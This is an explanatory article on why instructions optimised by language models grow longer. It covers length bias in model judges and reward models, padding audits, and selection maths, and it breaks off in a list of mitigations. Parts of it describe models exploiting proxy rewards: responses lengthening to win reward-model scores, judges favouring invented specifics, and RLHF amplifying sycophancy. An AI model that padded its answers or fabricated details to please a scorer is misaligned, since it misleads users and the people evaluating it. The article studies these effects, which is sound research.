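# Length penalties and bloat in instructions optimised by language models

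## Optimised text, its judges, and what counts as bloat

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, does a task by continuing the text it receives. That text usually includes a prompt, a fixed set of instructions from a developer on how to do the task. Developers used to write all prompts by hand, but many now have another language model rewrite them while a program scores the new versions and keeps the best. The new prompts are often much longer than the originals. Sometimes the extra words improve the model's work. When they don't, engineers call them bloat, and a common remedy is a length penalty, which lowers a prompt's score as it gets longer.

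### Propose, score, select

Take an online shop whose customer-service assistant starts from these 60 words:

> You answer customers of an online shop. Be polite and brief. Use the order record to say where a parcel is and when it should arrive. If the customer wants a refund, explain the thirty-day rule and open a request. Never promise a date that the record does not show. If you cannot help, pass the conversation to a colleague.

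A customer complains that her replacement went to an old address because the assistant never asked for her current one. Somebody adds a rule to confirm the delivery address before sending anything. The next week the assistant quotes a refund in the wrong currency, and somebody adds a rule about currencies. After twenty such reports, at 25 words a rule, the prompt is 560 words long.

Teams often do this by hand. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe the process at the financial company Nubank. When an evaluation finds a failure, such as an agent skipping address verification, the team traces it to one component of the prompt, fixes that component and runs the evaluation again.

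An optimiser automates the round. It needs a seed (here the 60 words), a set of example conversations, and an objective, which is the quantity to raise. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a guide to a programming library for language-model software, describes a three-step loop. The optimiser runs the current prompt on the examples and scores each result. It passes the examples and scores to a language model, the proposer, which writes new instructions. Then it reruns the examples with the new instructions and keeps the candidates that score best. The loop repeats until the budget runs out. In the shop's case, the proposer would read the address complaint and write the address rule itself, possibly with a paragraph of explanation. The whole addition would stay if the score went up.

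Both the prompt and the response can grow, but a longer prompt does not necessarily produce a longer response. A rule that limits answers to two sentences, for example, adds a few words to the prompt but shortens the responses the model sends to customers. Nubank added "conciseness budgets" of this sort to its agents. Most experiments with length penalties concern responses, and prompt length is the newer problem.

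How length affects a score depends on what does the scoring. The simplest scorer is an answer key: the shop knows when each parcel arrived, and a program can compare that date with the date in the response. The length of the response doesn't affect the result. Politeness has no answer key, so the shop could train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to give new responses a numerical score. Or it could use a judge, a general-purpose language model that a developer asks, in ordinary language, to score or compare texts, usually against a rubric. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a judge for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Reward models and judges can both have a length bias, a tendency to rate the longer of two equally good texts higher. A judge also has its own prompt, which an optimiser can rewrite too.

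### Two versions of the loop

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present an optimiser (the name stands for Genetic-Pareto) that revises prompts using feedback on their failures. It picks a prompt from a pool of candidates and runs it on a small batch of training examples, three at a time in their experiments. A language model, the proposer, then receives the responses, the scores and, where the scorer can supply it, a written comment such as "sent the replacement before confirming the address". The proposer also has a standing instruction to put every niche and domain-specific fact it can find into the new prompt. If the new prompt beats its parent on the same three examples, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set. GEPA chooses the next prompt to rewrite from the candidates that hold the top score on at least one validation example, even if their average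 is not the best. It drops any that another candidate dominates and draws from the rest at random, with better odds for those that win on more examples. At the end it returns the candidate with the best validation average, and the reported result comes from a test set that the optimiser never used. No step in this procedure takes length into account. GEPA's developers state plainly that it does not aim for brevity, so a user who wants short prompts has to put length into the metric.

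Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies a similar loop to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, instead of its instructions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model rates them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. During this training, the responses can grow longer rather than the instructions. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that developers can easily optimise it too far. In areas such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers can replace the reward model with that check.

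Goodhart's law is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising a proxy can be expected to improve the true objective at first, until the correlation between them breaks down and further optimisation makes the true objective worse. If the shop's judge gives marks for thoroughness, the assistant might first add the tracking number and the delivery window, which customers want, and later add an explanation of how parcels are sorted, which they don't need.

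### A definition

Bloat is growth in a text's length that does not improve its held-out quality, meaning its performance on examples that were not used to propose or select the text. The word comes from genetic programming, a field in which computer programs evolve by mutation and selection. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes Poli and colleagues' definition, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness", and gives the example of a block of code behind a condition that is never true, which can grow indefinitely without changing what the program does.

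Fitness in that definition is the score the optimiser sees, and for prompts this is too generous. A rule that mentions order 48213 by number will raise the score on the conversation about order 48213 and help no other customer. On one benchmark in *SAGE* (2026), an optimiser piled up disambiguation rules until the prompt reached about 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the result carried over poorly to the test set. So the test has to use unseen examples. Write L(p) for the length of a prompt p and Q(p) for its held-out quality. The step from p to a new version p′ is bloat when

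L(p′) > L(p) and Q(p′) ≤ Q(p).

A developer can only estimate Q from a finite set of examples, so a small measured gain may be luck, which is why the bracketed "significant" in the older definition matters. The choice of p also matters. Growing the shop's prompt from 60 to 560 words may raise quality overall even though eight of the twenty rules do nothing, and the only way to find those eight is to delete rules and score the prompt again. A single before-and-after comparison hides the useless rules, particularly when prompts keep growing after the score levels off, as they did in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026).

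Verbosity differs from bloat in that it is a matter of style, the use of more words than the content needs. The shop's seed could have been verbose before it had grown at all, and a prompt made up of terse rules can still be badly bloated. Length bias is a property of the scorer. It can cause bloat, though prompts also grow under scorers that take no account of length.

Much of the growth in optimised instructions is useful. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, one part of a question-answering system began with a one-line instruction that did little more than name its inputs and output. GEPA expanded it into several hundred words on how to search for the missing piece of an answer. With GPT-4.1 mini, the system scored 69% on 300 unseen questions, compared with 38% before optimisation. Other parts of the system changed too, so the gain cannot be attributed to that instruction alone.

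Nubank's example is more like the shop's case, but its evidence is weaker. Gupta and colleagues wanted a judge to check whether an agent had collected a customer's address before reissuing a card. With their hand-written prompt of about 12 lines, the judge marked conversations as failures even when nobody had asked for a new card. GEPA's version ran to about 80 lines and included a list of the required address fields and a four-step decision tree. Accuracy on held-out conversations rose from 68.9% to 88.9%, but the test set was only 30% of 90 conversations, or about 27. The long prompt got 24 of these right and the short one between 18 and 19 on average, while a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have got 21. The added length was probably useful, but these figures don't show whether all 80 lines were necessary.

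Some authors use "bloat" for length alone. *ESPO* (2026) applies the word to anything beyond 1.2 times the length of the seed, so Nubank's 80 lines would count as bloat however well they work. This threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't measure whether the extra text helps, which is what a developer most wants to know. *Textual User Taste* (2026) compares seven versions of a prompt for writing user profiles. The longest version produced the most factual and coherent profiles, and a shorter one produced the most specific. Judges gave those scores, so they are weak evidence about quality, but they are enough to show that length alone can't identify bloat.

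### Two hard cases

Suppose the shop adds a rule that customers who report a smoking battery in their parcel should be told to move away from it and call the fire brigade. The rule matters in one conversation out of ten thousand. A held-out set of 300 conversations, a respectable size in this literature, has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰) of containing at least one such case. The shop would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. So the rule will very likely make no difference to measured quality, and the developer will count it as bloat.

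That verdict is wrong because the estimate of Q is wrong. If one mishandled battery costs the shop 50,000 euros and the rule prevents it, the rule is worth 5 euros per conversation, probably more than the other twenty put together. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about banking, where a mishap in a single case can bring significant losses. Test conversations that include the rare event, weighted by its frequency and damage, would correct the estimate. Ordinary test sets are far too coarse for this. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) found a validation set of 24 tasks too noisy to show which components of the score had improved, and used 200 unseen tasks for the breakdown instead. A rule that makes no difference on a few hundred examples is bloat only if those examples include the situation it is for.

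Repeating an instruction can be useful even when it adds no information. Suppose the assistant breaks the rule against promising dates in 60 of 1,000 held-out conversations. The developer copies the rule to the end of the prompt, and the breaches fall to 20. An editor would cut the second copy, but it counts as useful growth under the definition, which depends only on the effect on the model's work.

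This seems the right answer. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, tell developers to remove redundancy from long prompts and also to reinforce key instructions throughout a conversation. Both pieces of advice can be sound if the test is whether the repetition works. But under this test, whether text is bloat depends on the model. Nubank found that GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's data before responding even when not instructed to, while GPT-5 did so only when explicitly instructed. The instruction is therefore probably unnecessary in a prompt for GPT-4.1, but an agent running on GPT-5 fails without it. The shop's second copy could likewise become useless when the shop changes models.

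### What extra length costs

Cost alone is often a weak reason to keep instructions short. Providers charge for every token a model reads, and the model reads the whole prompt at each call. The shop's extra 500 words are roughly 670 tokens, which would add 670 dollars over a million calls at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens. Few companies would notice that amount. The cost is higher for prompts of many thousands of tokens and for agents that call a model dozens of times per task. It is lower when the provider stores the unchanging part of a prompt between calls. Tian and colleagues cite a claim by Amazon's cloud division that such caching cuts cost by up to 90% and delay by up to 85%.

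Delay matters more when a customer is waiting. *Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026), a post from the customer-service vendor Decagon, rates prompts above 5,000 characters as too slow for live use but gives no timings.

The effect of extra text on the model's attention is harder to measure. Tian and colleagues hold that irrelevant text dilutes critical instructions and that conflicting directives make behaviour unpredictable, but they surveyed known defects and measured neither effect. The second concern at least has some arithmetic behind it, since five rules make 10 pairs that could contradict each other and twenty rules make 190.

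People have to read the prompt as well. A maintainer who joins the shop next year will find a sentence about smoking batteries and a duplicated line about dates, with no note explaining why either is there. Tian and colleagues describe how newcomers tend to delete odd-looking phrases and bring back the defects those phrases prevented. GEPA's developers would rather nobody tuned a prompt of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens by hand. That may be sensible advice about tuning, but someone at the shop still has to know what its assistant may promise a customer.

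## Whether model judges prefer longer text

Suppose the shop's assistant has two equally good replies to a customer, a and b, and a is longer. A judge's length bias on such pairs is

B = P(judge prefers a) − P(judge prefers b).

A judge that ignores length has B = 0, whether it calls every pair a tie or picks each reply half the time. A judge that always picks the longer reply has B = 1, and a negative B means the judge prefers shorter text. For a judge that marks texts one at a time, the bias is the average difference between the marks of a and b.

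The hard part is making sure that the replies really are equally good, because longer replies often contain more. A reply that gives the parcel's location might take ten words, and one that adds the arrival date might take twenty. If a judge awards one mark for each fact the customer needs, its marks will rise with length even though length has no effect on them. More generally, suppose that a judge's mark is S = αQ + βL + noise, where Q is quality and L is length. A straight line fitted to marks and lengths alone has the slope

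β + α · Cov(Q, L) / Var(L).

β is the part of the slope due to length bias, and the rest reflects whether longer texts happen to be better or worse. The slope can therefore be positive without any length bias if the longer texts are better, and it can be zero despite a bias towards length if they ramble.

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions from the raw correlation between length and score. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.15 between the length of an answer and a judge's score, and takes this as a sign that verbosity has little effect on the score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of two smaller, specially trained models but did not score higher. However, if the extra text made GPT-5's answers worse, a fair judge would have given them lower scores, so an unchanged score would be a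 sign of bias toward longer text.

Whether judges prefer longer text can also depend on which length one measures. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) had judges compare simulated interviews and instructed them to disregard length. Longer interviews ranked slightly lower, while interviews with longer utterances ranked higher, and utterance length had the stronger effect. The researchers conclude that the instruction works, but their regression leaves out quality, so it can't really show that.

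### Accuracy when the better answer is shorter

One way to take account of quality is to use pairs in which people have already chosen the better answer. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as a gap in accuracy:

LB = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

Suppose the shop's staff label 200 pairs of replies. In 100 pairs the better reply is the longer one, and the judge agrees with the staff 90 times. In the other 100 the better reply is shorter, and the judge agrees 60 times. Overall accuracy is 75%, which doesn't show the 30-point gap between the two groups. The same judge would score 84% if the better reply were the longer one in 160 of the 200 pairs.

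The gap can appear even when the judge has no length bias. If the better long replies explain a refund procedure that the replies paired with them leave out, while the better short replies are only a little less repetitive than the alternatives, a fair judge will make more mistakes on the second group. The measure also relies on the human labels being correct, so if the staff like long replies, some of the judge's bias will count as accuracy.

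*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares model judges with human annotators in several languages. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than the annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while two small models favoured them about 2 points less. The pairs that the annotators called ties are the most useful evidence, because they come closest to equal quality. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. In the notation above, 68.7% is a bias of about 0.37 among the tied pairs where the judge picked a winner.

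Without such a comparison, how often a judge picks the longer answer is hard to interpret. In *REPA* (2025), which uses Russian-language answers, the judge GigaChat Lite picked the longer one in up to 56.8% of cases for one type of error, while two other judges stayed below 40%. Either figure could reflect fair judging, depending on how often the longer answer was better.

### Padding and cutting

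A padding test lengthens an answer with text that contributes nothing, so researchers don't have to find equally good answers of different lengths. The padded version is no better than the original, and usually a little worse, so a judge that prefers it has a length bias. *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats the answer's own sentences, which works in any language. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) has a language model add phrases that are "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant", which resembles real verbosity more closely.

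The test's reliability depends on the filler. A model told to elaborate without adding facts may make a terse answer clearer, in which case a judge could reasonably prefer the longer version. Repeating sentences avoids this problem, but the repetition is so easy to spot that a judge could reject it and still prefer answers with fluent padding.

A truncation test pairs a complete answer with a copy that has been cut short. The longer version is better, so choosing it isn't evidence of bias, and a judge that always picks the longer text would get every pair right. The test is useful for checking judges that seem unbiased because their padding score is zero or negative. A judge could get such a score by preferring short text or picking at random, but it would then do badly on truncated answers.

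If the questions have answer keys, a researcher can vary length independently of correctness. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct short solutions with incorrect long ones, and incorrect short ones with correct long ones. In its hardest cases, the correct solution is a bare final answer and the wrong one is a full chain of plausible reasoning. A researcher can then measure the gap in a judge's accuracy between the two kinds of pairs without relying on anyone's taste, but only where answers are right or wrong.

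### Two audits that disagree

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early findings on whether model judges prefer longer text. In 2023, Saito and colleagues reported that GPT-4, as a judge, tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality, and Shen and colleagues found a similar shortcut in reward models. In 2024, Chiang and Lee used questions that needed no calculation and found that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong and a short one was right. Hu and colleagues attributed most of the advantage of long responses to the amount of information they carry, and Dubois and colleagues proposed a way to correct judges' win rates for length.

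Two audits from 2026 reach different conclusions about newer judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran padding and truncation tests on five models between April and June 2025. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers averaging 64 words, then expanded them to an average of 178 words without adding facts. With a minimal prompt that asked only for a verdict and a reason, three judges favoured the longer version, with padding scores (B, as defined above) of +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 long answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, and all five judges usually recognised the complete answer.

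| Judge | Padding score, minimal prompt | Padding score, step-by-step reasoning | Padding score, reasoning and rubric | Complete answer chosen, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

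The sample is small, at 50 pairs. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance unless Claude called nearly all the other pairs ties. In 16 of the pairs, the supposed expansion was also shorter than the original. Soumik scored each verdict by which text was actually longer, so in those pairs a judge that preferred the longer text was choosing the original answer. The high scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be explained by chance, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

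A judge's preference for length also depends on its prompt. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o's padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's preference for shorter text disappeared. A prompt that combined this reasoning with a five-part rubric, and showed each pair in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers from 58% to 69.5%, but it also raised Claude's padding score to +0.14. So a developer who tunes a judge to agree with people may make it more favourable to padding without noticing.

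Formatting affected four of the five judges more than length did. They preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, by as much as 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If longer answers in a test also have more formatting, some of the apparent length bias will be a preference for formatting.

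Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, a set of questions with pairs of model answers and human verdicts. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for every judge. They suggest that evaluators no longer need to give verbosity bias much prominence when judges compare pairs under standard rubrics, but they warn against generalising to other rubrics and tasks.

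The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because the 21 judges include all five of Soumik's. Some providers may have updated the models behind those names between the two audits. But Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are published, scored +0.44 in one audit and 0.0011 in the other.

Differences in the prompt could explain part of it. Norman and colleagues used a single template and switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it, and Soumik's results suggest that reasoning can increase a preference for length. The rubric matters too. Under a common one, which Zou and colleagues quote, the judge is to consider "depth, and level of detail", so a judge that follows it should often prefer the longer answer. The sample prompt in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) instead includes a conciseness criterion, that the answer be "appropriately brief without unnecessary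 filler". A judge that prefers the longer answer could be showing bias under that prompt, but could be following instructions under the common rubric.

The measures differ most. The two texts in each of Soumik's pairs have the same content, so little besides length can affect the judge's choice. MT-Bench pairs often contain one plainly better answer, so even a strong length bias can end up deciding only the close calls. Human annotators called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs in Soumik's sample ties. If a judge had a length bias of 0.44 on those 97, length made no difference to the other 303, and the better answer was the longer one in half of those 303, the judge's net preference for longer text over all 400 would be about 0.11.

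That is a big reduction, but 0.11 is still ten times the highest correlation that Norman and colleagues report. Their figures are suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, and the correlations for all 21 judges were roughly half of that or less. The judges rated the same pairs, so their errors aren't independent. Longer answers may have tended to be worse, which would offset a length bias, but it would be quite a coincidence for the two effects to cancel so exactly in every judge. The small figures could also be an artefact of the calculation. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, and if they combined the results without reversing the length difference when they swapped the answers, a real preference would cancel to nearly zero. This is only a guess, but anyone could check it once the individual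 verdicts are public.

For now, Soumik's small controlled test is better evidence about padding than the much larger set of correlations. The tied pairs in PRIMEAPE are consistent with its result. A developer can't infer from either audit how a particular judge will behave under a particular rubric, but can test the judge with 50 padded answers, which take little effort to make.

### When detail outweighs truth

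Extra text can be subtler than filler. Zou and colleagues studied models that judge answers to questions about images, and found that an answer could win by offering more specifics, even false ones. In one example, the judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly says that the image doesn't show the name. The judge prefers the other, which supplies a name and claims that it appears on a bench. When asked the question directly, the same model says that the name can't be determined.

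The researchers call this informativeness bias and measure it with another accuracy gap. GPT-4o decided, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair offered more explanation, facts, context or examples. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59 points. The gap was 32.9 points when the researchers split the same benchmark by length.

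Longer answers are usually more informative, so the two gaps overlap. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement on pairs of nearly equal length, and GPT-4o's informativeness gap fell from 59 points to 44.6. Across four judges and two benchmarks, gaps of 26 to 45.5 points remained, so most of the preference for detail persisted. Zou and colleagues call informativeness the root of length bias, which fits these results but doesn't follow from them.

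GPT-4o supplied the informativeness labels and was also one of the judges, so its gap may partly reflect its own criteria for informativeness. However, the other judges, which did none of the labelling, showed gaps of a similar kind. All the judges were also poor at using the images. Removing the image reduced GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%. A judge that can check facts against a text might do better.

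The finding still exposes a gap in padding tests. These tests lengthen a reply without adding apparent information, so they don't measure whether a judge prefers a reply that is longer because it contains invented details. Suppose the shop's order record shows no delivery date. One reply says so, and another says that the parcel left the warehouse this morning and will arrive on Friday. A judge that rejects every repeated sentence in a padding test could still choose the second reply, particularly if it isn't given the order record.

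Having the judge check the facts first helps somewhat. Zou and colleagues told the judge to correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into a reference, and compare the answers with that reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. Its length gap fell to 20.3 points, but its informativeness gap was still 44.8.

### Judging long documents

Most of this evidence comes from short texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that MT-Bench answers average 194 tokens. Optimised prompts can be thousands of tokens long, such as the 12,000-token prompt in *SAGE*.

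Chen and colleagues collected expert verdicts on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, surveys and creative writing. They split each of six datasets into four equal groups by length and measured the accuracy of four strong model judges in each group, without giving them a rubric or reference answer. Accuracy generally fell as length increased in three of the datasets. In a set of Chinese research reports, it peaked in the second-shortest group, and in creative writing, some judges were more accurate on longer pieces. A set of medical reviews showed no consistent pattern.

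These results concern reliability rather than length bias, since a judge that is less accurate on long documents may score them too high or too low. Some of its errors do look like the informativeness problem, though. One 12,000-token report answered a question about simulating an electric field around a molecule of uncertain orientation. It covered software syntax and general background at length but gave only a few sentences to the orientation, which was the point of the question. The judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A single case can't establish a tendency, and the judge might have been as generous to a short report that missed the point. But a report that long gives a judge many sound passages to credit and makes it harder to notice that the important one is nearly missing.

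### Optimised texts and instructions

All these tests used ordinary answers, some with mechanical changes, and nobody had revised them repeatedly to suit the judge under test. An average over such answers can understate how much added text an optimiser could get the judge to reward, because an optimiser can try many additions and keep only those the judge prefers. If Claude called no ties, its score of −0.12 would mean that it preferred the longer text in 22 of the 50 pairs. Even a judge with a slight average preference for brevity could therefore reward a good deal of extra text.

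The tests also almost always use responses rather than instructions. One search found no studies in which a judge rates prompts or lists of principles directly, although such studies may exist. The results for responses may not carry over to instructions, because a reader can often spot padding in a response by comparing it with the question, but an unnecessary rule in a prompt is harder to spot. A judge that read the shop's 560-word prompt beside the 60-word seed would see twenty sensible rules about addresses, currencies and refunds, and could not tell from reading them which eight were useless.

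## How selection by a biased scorer lengthens text

A scorer's slight preference for longer text rarely decides a single comparison, because quality and chance matter more. But an optimiser makes many comparisons and builds each round on the winner of the last. Random changes in length tend to cancel out over these rounds, while the small increases caused by the bias add up.

### The Price equation

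George Price worked out an equation for this kind of change while studying natural selection. It holds for any population whose members leave descendants, which includes candidate texts. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. For length, it is

ΔL̄ = Cov(w, L)/w̄ + E(w · ΔL)/w̄.

L̄ is the average length of the candidates in a round, and ΔL̄ is how much that average changes by the next round. A candidate's fitness, w, is the number of descendants it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. ΔL is how much longer a candidate's descendants are, on average, than the candidate.

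The selection term, Cov(w, L)/w̄, is positive when longer candidates leave more descendants. The transmission term, E(w · ΔL)/w̄, is the average change in length made by edits, weighted by fitness so that candidates without descendants don't count.

Suppose the shop is optimising its help page on refunds. Eight versions average 200 words. The judge picks one with 210 words, and the proposer rewrites it into eight new versions that average 225. The average rises by 25 words, of which selection contributes 10 and the edits 15. When a single winner is the parent of the whole next round, the selection term is the winner's length minus the average length in the round it won.

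The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the change, and some biologists therefore dismiss it as a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank had used the word tautology himself, but he argues that separating selection from everything else is still useful. He also accepts that the equation doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. Predicting thirty rounds of growth requires assumptions about how the candidates vary and what the judge rewards.

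### Ten words a round

The following numbers are invented for illustration. In each round, the proposer writes eight versions of the refund page, whose lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words. It adds no words on average, so the transmission term is zero. The judge's score is

S = Q + 0.004 × L + noise,

where quality Q and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and neither depends on length.

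This judge adds 0.2 points for 50 extra words. If two versions are equally good and 50 words apart, it picks the longer one about 56% of the time. This bias is realistic. For Soumik's padded answers, which were 114 words longer on average, the same formula gives a padding score of about 0.25, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.24.

Length contributes 0.004 × 50 = 0.2 to the spread of the scores, and the total standard deviation is √(1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.43. The correlation between length and score is therefore 0.2/1.43 ≈ 0.14. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner is longer than the average candidate by about

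0.14 × 1.42 × 50 ≈ 10 words.

If the spread stays constant, thirty rounds add about 300 words, and the page grows from 200 words to 500.

These 10 words are easy to miss in one round, because the winner is still shorter than average about 42% of the time. After 30 rounds, the bias would have added about 300 words, but luck alone would typically move the length by some 270 words in either direction, so about one run in seven would still end with a shorter page than it began with. The effect of luck grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds the bias would have added about 1,000 words, against a typical 500 from luck.

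Measuring quality would hardly reveal the problem, because the winner's quality still rises by about 1 point a round, only 1% less than under an unbiased judge. The page gets longer as it gets better, but the added length contributes nothing to the improvement.

Averaging several verdicts for each candidate wouldn't help. Even with no noise, quality would rise by 1.4 points a round and length by 14 words, which is still 10 words per point of quality. The ratio gets much worse once the candidates are nearly equal in quality. If the standard deviation of Q falls to 0.2, the page gains about 14 words and 0.05 points of quality a round, or about 250 words per point. A long run that has already found the main improvements would therefore mostly add length.

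The constant spread is the most doubtful assumption. Halving the spread from 50 words to 25 cuts growth to 2.5 words a round, because length varies less and has less effect on the score. If the spread instead stays at a quarter of the page's length, growth accelerates, and the page passes 500 words in the fourteenth round.

Choosing between two candidates instead of eight would reduce growth to about 4 words a round. Growth would also slow if the judge stopped rewarding length beyond some point, or if longer pages became worse. Edits that shorten the page can also offset selection. Frank's earlier article in the same series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), describes how two such opposing forces can balance. A proposer that trimmed 2.5% from every winner would remove 10 words from a 400-word page, as many as selection adds, so growth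 would stop at that length.

### The same covariance in theory

The result doesn't depend on normal distributions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of models to agree with users' false beliefs, but they prove their theorems for any bounded trait. Length qualifies, since every model has an output limit. When a scorer picks the best of N responses, the average of a trait g changes by

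N · Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹),

where U is the share of responses that score no higher than the one in question. This is the selection term with fitness N · Uᴺ⁻¹, whose average is 1. With N = 8, a response in the middle of the ranking has a fitness of 0.06, and one at the 90th percentile has a fitness of 3.8.

In reinforcement learning, fitness is an exponential function of the reward, and Shapira and colleagues obtain a covariance of the same form. As optimisation gets stronger, a few responses with extremely high rewards can dominate that covariance and reverse its sign. So a judge with no average length bias could still lengthen text if its highest marks went mostly to long responses.

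Bloat also occurs in genetic programming. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Tackett concluded in 1994 that programs grow in proportion to selection pressure, and that bloat doesn't occur when selection ignores fitness. This is evidence that selection contributes to bloat, but not that a biased scorer is responsible.

### Reinforcement learning in 2023

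Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the success of RLHF came from length. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings, so their numbers are dated. WebGPT has general questions with long answers that people compared. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as the preferences. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote one reply to be helpful and another to be unhelpful.

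Training lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the higher reward came from this growth, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins accounted for 2.0% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. The rest came from the shift towards longer responses. Stack's share may be high because its responses were already near the length limit.

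A weakness of the bins is that trained and untrained responses on WebGPT and Stack rarely had the same length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer. The shares were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%, so length remained the main source of reward on WebGPT and RLCD. Gains from length aren't necessarily due to padding, though, because a longer answer can contain more information.

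They also trained models with a reward that took no account of content:

R = 1 − |length/T − 1|.

This reward is highest when a response hits a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of language models standing in for human annotators compared responses from models trained on this reward with those from the starting model. The panel preferred the trained models' responses 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, respectively. For models trained on the learned reward, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

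The panel may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while responses from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drift discouraged repetition, so the model gained length by writing more descriptive answers. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD but stayed at 58% on Stack.

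### Where the bias came from

The preference data favoured longer responses only mildly, with the longer one preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among eight responses to the same question, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the models' confident predictions followed length even when this made the predictions wrong.

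These correlations are about four to five times the one in the refund example. The longest of eight responses exceeded the average by 41 tokens on WebGPT, 46 on Stack and 58 on RLCD. If reward rises roughly linearly with length, the selection term for choosing the highest-reward response of eight can be estimated by multiplying each of these figures by the correlation for that dataset. This gives about 30, 25 and 39 tokens, respectively, in a single round.

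Responses grew longer even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, lengthened them to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

### Seven attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the reinforcement learning:

- They tripled the penalty for drifting from the starting model.
- They replaced responses above a length threshold with others from the same batch, so that the model didn't learn from the long ones.
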